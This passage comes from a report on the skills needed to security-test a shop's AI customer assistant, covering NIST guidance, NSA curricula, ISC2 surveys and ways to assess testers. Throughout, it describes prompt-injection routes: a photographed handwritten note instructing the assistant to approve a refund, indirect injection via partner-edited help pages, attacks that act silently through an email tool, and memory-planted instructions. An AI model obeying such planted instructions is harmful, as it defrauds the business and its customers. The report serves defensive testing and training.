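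The draft gives its highest priority to general awareness of AI system security and its second-highest to training specialists in the subject. That order seems backwards for a company about to test an agent, but the ranking deserves little weight. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) reports that reviewers wanted clearer definitions of the priorities and a clearer explanation of how NIST set them. NIST proposed dropping the priorities as one option.

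The training entries name prompt injection only in the column on using AI for defence, alongside attacks on machine learning, changes in a model's performance and the forensic examination of AI systems. A company that read only the column on securing AI would find the broader term "adversarial input", which covers prompt injection, but its staff would not learn to recognise injection from that term.

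The draft also shows how quickly references go out of date. Megas and colleagues repeatedly refer readers to "LLM03 Supply Chain" in OWASP's list, but in the 2026 edition LLM03 is excessive agency, so a trainer who looked up the number there would teach the wrong threat.

### Two college curricula compared

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has set out two programmes of study in AI and cybersecurity for colleges. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), slides from a July webinar, lists their subjects. Both programmes start with the same seven subjects: cybersecurity fundamentals, computer components, basic programming, AI fundamentals, machine learning, mathematics, and AI governance, law and ethics.

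| | SecureAI | AICyber |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting AI systems | Using AI in cybersecurity work |
| Further core subjects | Computer science, advanced mathematics, securing the AI lifecycle, machine-learning algorithms, deep learning, adversarial learning | Basic networking, network defence, AI for security assessment |
| Choice of one | Selecting, evaluating and specifying models, or managing AI risk | Defensive or offensive uses of AI |
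| Colleges with an approved programme | 3 | 10 |

One college offers both, so there are 12 colleges in all. SecureAI is much closer to the shop's needs, but far fewer colleges have had it approved, perhaps partly because it is more demanding.

Students on SecureAI can apparently choose the subject on models instead of the one on managing AI risk, where they would most naturally learn to decide whether a harm matters enough to test for. Teachers may cover this elsewhere, perhaps under the AI lifecycle, since a subject's title doesn't show everything a class covers.

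These courses are hard to keep current. Their developers had six months and reported that AI was changing faster than they could write the material. Colleges must show every five years that their courses still match the requirements, but OWASP's list has changed twice since late 2024, so nobody should expect a degree to supply up-to-date threat knowledge. A college can still teach students why a language model can treat data as instructions, which will help them understand next year's list.

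Employers can read the outline of a professional certification in the same way. They should check whether candidates have to choose threats for a described system and explain why they left one out, or only recognise the names of attacks. They should also check when the outline was last revised and whether holders must requalify.

### Current threats, fundamentals or a mixed team

Some practitioners treat knowledge of current threats as a core requirement because threat catalogues change from year to year. A tester who didn't know that OWASP had widened its definition of system prompt leakage would have no reason to check whether the shop's tool descriptions could leak. These practitioners would not consider someone who last studied the subject two years ago qualified to exclude any threat from testing.

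Others put more weight on lasting fundamentals, such as access control, experimental method, trust boundaries (the points where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system) and least privilege (giving each person or program only the access its job requires). Someone who understands these would ask who can write to the search index, regardless of which attack is in the news.

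Much of NIST's work supports this view. It built more than half of its AI security list from existing statements. In the profile, Megas and colleagues answer many entries with "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", including the one on learning from security tests. NIST also expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software. The FFmpeg flaw that Microsoft's red team found is also consistent with this.

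This is limited support, because reusing a statement about access control shows that the subject still matters, but not that someone who learned it on ordinary databases can apply it to a language model. NIST also put the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" up for discussion in April because people disagreed about its use and meaning.

Megas and colleagues give an example of where old experience falls short. A conventional database query lets engineers tightly control which records it returns. A system that searches by meaning returns whatever seems related to the question, so it is harder to control what it shares. A tester used to databases might try three forbidden queries, see three refusals and move on, applying a sound principle but misunderstanding how retrieval works.

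The same thing can happen with prompt injection. An experienced web tester knows that parameterized queries permanently prevent many database injections. If the shop's developers told her they had fixed prompt injection by putting quotation marks around incoming emails, she might test the fix once and accept it. If she understood language models, she would expect the attack to work on some attempts and fail on others, and she would look for protection outside the model.

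The remaining view is that no single person needs to know all this, provided the team does. In the shop, the developer knows what writes to the search index, the support manager knows which refunds would harm the business, and an outside tester knows which attack texts have worked lately. ETSI comes close to this view by tailoring training to roles and requiring developers to support operators' tests. Megas and colleagues also want companies to learn from tests run jointly with their model and data suppliers.

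Unlike a single expert, a mixed team can miss a threat because its members wrongly assume they all know the same facts. The developer may assume the tester knows that the discount-code partner edits the help pages, while the tester assumes the developer would have mentioned him. The team may then exclude indirect injection from testing, even though both people are competent. One person has to own all the decisions and make sure the others have read the reasons for them. This person doesn't have to be the team's best attacker, but must understand the system well enough to ask where each fact came from.

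Fundamentals are a better requirement for security staff than knowledge of current threats, because they take a long time to learn and staff use them in every release. Current knowledge is easier to bring in from outside, through a catalogue, a supplier's notice or a few days of a specialist's time. But somebody has to know it is needed and look for it, so relying on outside sources is a poor plan if nobody has read a new edition of the catalogue for two years.

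### What each testing task demands

The table follows NIST's method of linking tasks to knowledge and applies it to the shop. The links are a proposal, not part of the NICE Framework.

| Task | Knowledge that lasts | Knowledge that dates | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documentation | Data flows, trust boundaries, permissions | What current models and tools can accept or do | Developer |
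| Selecting threats | Attackers' goals, preconditions, business harm | Catalogue entries and recent incidents | Tester and support manager |
| Excluding threats | How to check a fact and what would make it false | New ways round a restriction | Developer, and the manager who accepts the risk |
| Designing tests | Controls, repeats, reliable signs of success | Attack texts that work on strong models | Tester |
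| Judging results | Basic statistics, severity, business rules | How recent attacks hide their effects | Tester and support manager |
| Retesting | Version control, how one part depends on another | Supplier changes and new catalogue editions | Developer, with the supplier's help |

Outdated knowledge does the most damage when a team uses it to exclude a threat from testing. Suppose release 1.2 lets customers upload photographs of damaged goods. A tester who learned the subject when chatbots accepted only text might rule out injection through photographs because nobody can type into one. The exclusion record would look tidy, and the reason it gave was once true, but the supplier's current model reads text in images, so a customer could photograph a handwritten note telling the assistant to approve a refund.

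The mistake would also be hard to notice later. The shop would test release 1.2, see no failures under "images" because it had no image tests, and carry the exclusion over to release 1.3. A colleague who knew nothing about recent attacks could still have prevented this by asking what happens to the photograph after the customer uploads it.

In test design, outdated knowledge mostly leads to wasted tests. A tester who relies on role-play jailbreaks from 2023 may send 50 prompts ten times each to a model whose supplier long ago trained it to refuse them. The team can spare the time, but 500 clean runs may give it a harmful false sense of security.

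Testers also need current knowledge to judge results. An injection attack can leave no sign in the chatbot's reply, as in most scenarios of the 2026 competition. A tester who still thinks injection makes a chatbot say odd things will see a polite reply and record a pass, instead of first checking the email tool's log.

Following the latest news too closely wastes time in a different way. Suppose the tester reads about an attack that plants instructions in an agent's long-term memory, and spends two days trying to reproduce it on release 1.1. The shop's assistant keeps no memory between sessions, so the attack has nowhere to store its instructions. The tester could have ruled it out in a minute by asking where the instructions would be stored, without knowing more about the attack than the article said.

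The simplest safeguard against both kinds of mistake is probably to have someone with strong security fundamentals and someone who follows threat news read every exclusion before the manager signs it.

### Demand for skills and proof that they help

In the 2025 workforce study by ISC2, an association that certifies cybersecurity professionals, 41% of respondents said their security teams needed skills in artificial intelligence, more than chose any other subject. Cloud security came next at 36%, followed by risk assessment at 29% and application security at 28%. Penetration testing had 24%, and identity and access management 22%. These results appear in NIST's webinar slides.

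The share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and 95% reported at least one need. These figures cover every subject in the survey, not just AI. The slides omit sample sizes and full question wording, so readers cannot judge how precise the percentages are or whether the respondents resemble those in the shop's industry.

The answer "artificial intelligence" is also too broad for this purpose. One respondent might want an analyst who can use a chatbot to sort through alerts, while another might want a tester who can attack the company's own assistant. ISC2 also asked about teams' adoption of AI security tools, which suggests that many respondents had the first kind of work in mind. The approved college programmes also favour this kind of work.

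Risk assessment and application security are much closer to the work of choosing tests, and between a quarter and a third of respondents listed each. These answers could support an emphasis on fundamentals, while the 41% could support an emphasis on current knowledge. The survey does not settle which matters more, because respondents reported the skills their teams lack, not the skills that helped them find more flaws.

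ISC2's 2026 survey on AI is more informative about daily work. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said they had spent more time over the past year reviewing AI output and deciding when to act on it. About as many said they were at least sometimes expected to act on AI security output without understanding where it came from. This matters to testers who use a language model to grade the results of their attacks, because they need to know how often the model is wrong.

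In the same survey, 56% of respondents thought AI had reduced the need for entry-level security staff over the past year, while 12% thought it had increased it. Many people learn how permissions and logs work in practice in junior jobs, so having fewer of these jobs could make it harder for future testers to learn the basics. However, 53% agreed that AI was creating new types of entry-level role, so the work may be changing more than disappearing. These figures are respondents' impressions, not counts of jobs.

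None of these sources measured whether people with more AI security training choose better tests. The study by Adamov and colleagues came closer, but it compared two programs rather than two groups of people. Someone who has never heard of indirect injection will probably fail to test for it. It is much less certain that a three-day course on this year's attacks would help an experienced tester more than three days spent reading the system's permissions.

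An employer or a college could run a fairly simple trial to find out whether a course on current threats prepares testers to choose tests better than a course of the same length on fundamentals. It would randomly assign testers to one of the two courses, then have them all choose tests for the same unfamiliar systems. Graders would not know which course each tester had taken.

The trial would need more people than organisers might expect. Suppose the better course raised the average score from 12 to 14 out of 20, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 3. With 20 people on each course, the standard error of the difference would be 3 × √(2/20), or about 0.95. The 2-point improvement would be only about twice that, so the trial would fail to detect it roughly half the time. With 40 people on each course, it would fail to detect it about one time in six.

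### How an employer could assess competence

A multiple-choice exam can check whether a candidate knows the difference between direct and indirect prompt injection, but the employer has to give her a practical exercise to find out whether she can choose tests. It could give her half a day with the records of a small system and a list of 20 threats, and ask which threats she would test, which she would exclude and why.

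The records should contain a few deliberate faults. The data-flow diagram might leave out a connection that appears in the permissions list, or the system prompt might refer to a tool that is missing from the inventory. A good candidate will notice the contradiction and ask about it. The assessor should answer, because a tester in a real company can also ask the developer.

Assessors need to mark candidates' reasons separately from their yes-or-no decisions. With 20 decisions, a candidate who guessed at random would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, which is a tolerable risk. A more common problem is a candidate who makes the right decision for the wrong reason, such as excluding tool misuse because "it is low on the OWASP list" rather than because this release has no tools. That candidate will make the wrong decision once the system gains a tool.

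The assessor also has to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake. Suppose 12 of the 20 threats apply and the assessor gives one penalty point for each needless test. The table compares three candidates under two penalties for missing a threat that applies.

| Candidate | Applicable threats missed | Needless tests | Total at 5 points a miss | Total at 10 points a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
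| Tests everything | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Selects carefully, with one miss | 1 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Excludes too much | 3 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

The careful candidate beats the one who tests everything if the penalty for a missed threat is five points, but loses if it is ten. Neither penalty is right for every system. Missing a threat that would only change the assistant's tone might deserve one point, and missing the theft of order records 20. The assessor should set these values with the people who own the business risk, before seeing any answers. A limit on test runs would also help, because the candidate who tests everything would have to decide what to leave out.

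An answer key is hard to write because experts disagree. Two people should prepare answers separately and then discuss the differences, and the assessor should drop any threat on which they still disagree. A better method is to build a working copy of the system with known flaws, as the makers of practice applications do. If a candidate demonstrates a threat that the experts called impossible, the assessor should accept the answer and correct the key.

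A second exercise can test how candidates handle change. The assessor gives candidates the notes for the next release, in which the assistant gains an email tool, and asks which earlier test results are still valid. Candidates also receive two newly published attacks, only one of which applies to the system, and may look up anything they like. The exercise shows whether they can use new information, which matters more than whether they had already read about the attacks.

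To test how well a candidate judges results, an employer can show her 20 recorded attacks with the replies, tool logs and outgoing messages. The set should include attacks that succeeded despite a harmless reply and attacks that had no effect despite an alarming one. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*, which sets out the SAFE-AI framework, has an appendix of interview questions and answers for assessments. The employer could adapt these to see whether the candidate can get useful facts from a developer.

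If a team will share the work, the employer should assess the team together, because people who each do well alone may still fail to mention the one connection that matters. The employer can give the developer the diagram, the support manager the refund rules and the tester the attack catalogue, then check whether they pass the facts to the person who signs the exclusions.

A half-day exercise with an invented system is an imperfect guide to how someone will handle a year of real releases. After hiring someone, the employer can also have a colleague check the facts behind a random sample of the threats that person excluded from testing. The employer should repeat both the exercise and the sample check after a major catalogue revision. Each exercise should use a new system, because candidates talk to each other and a familiar system tests only memory.
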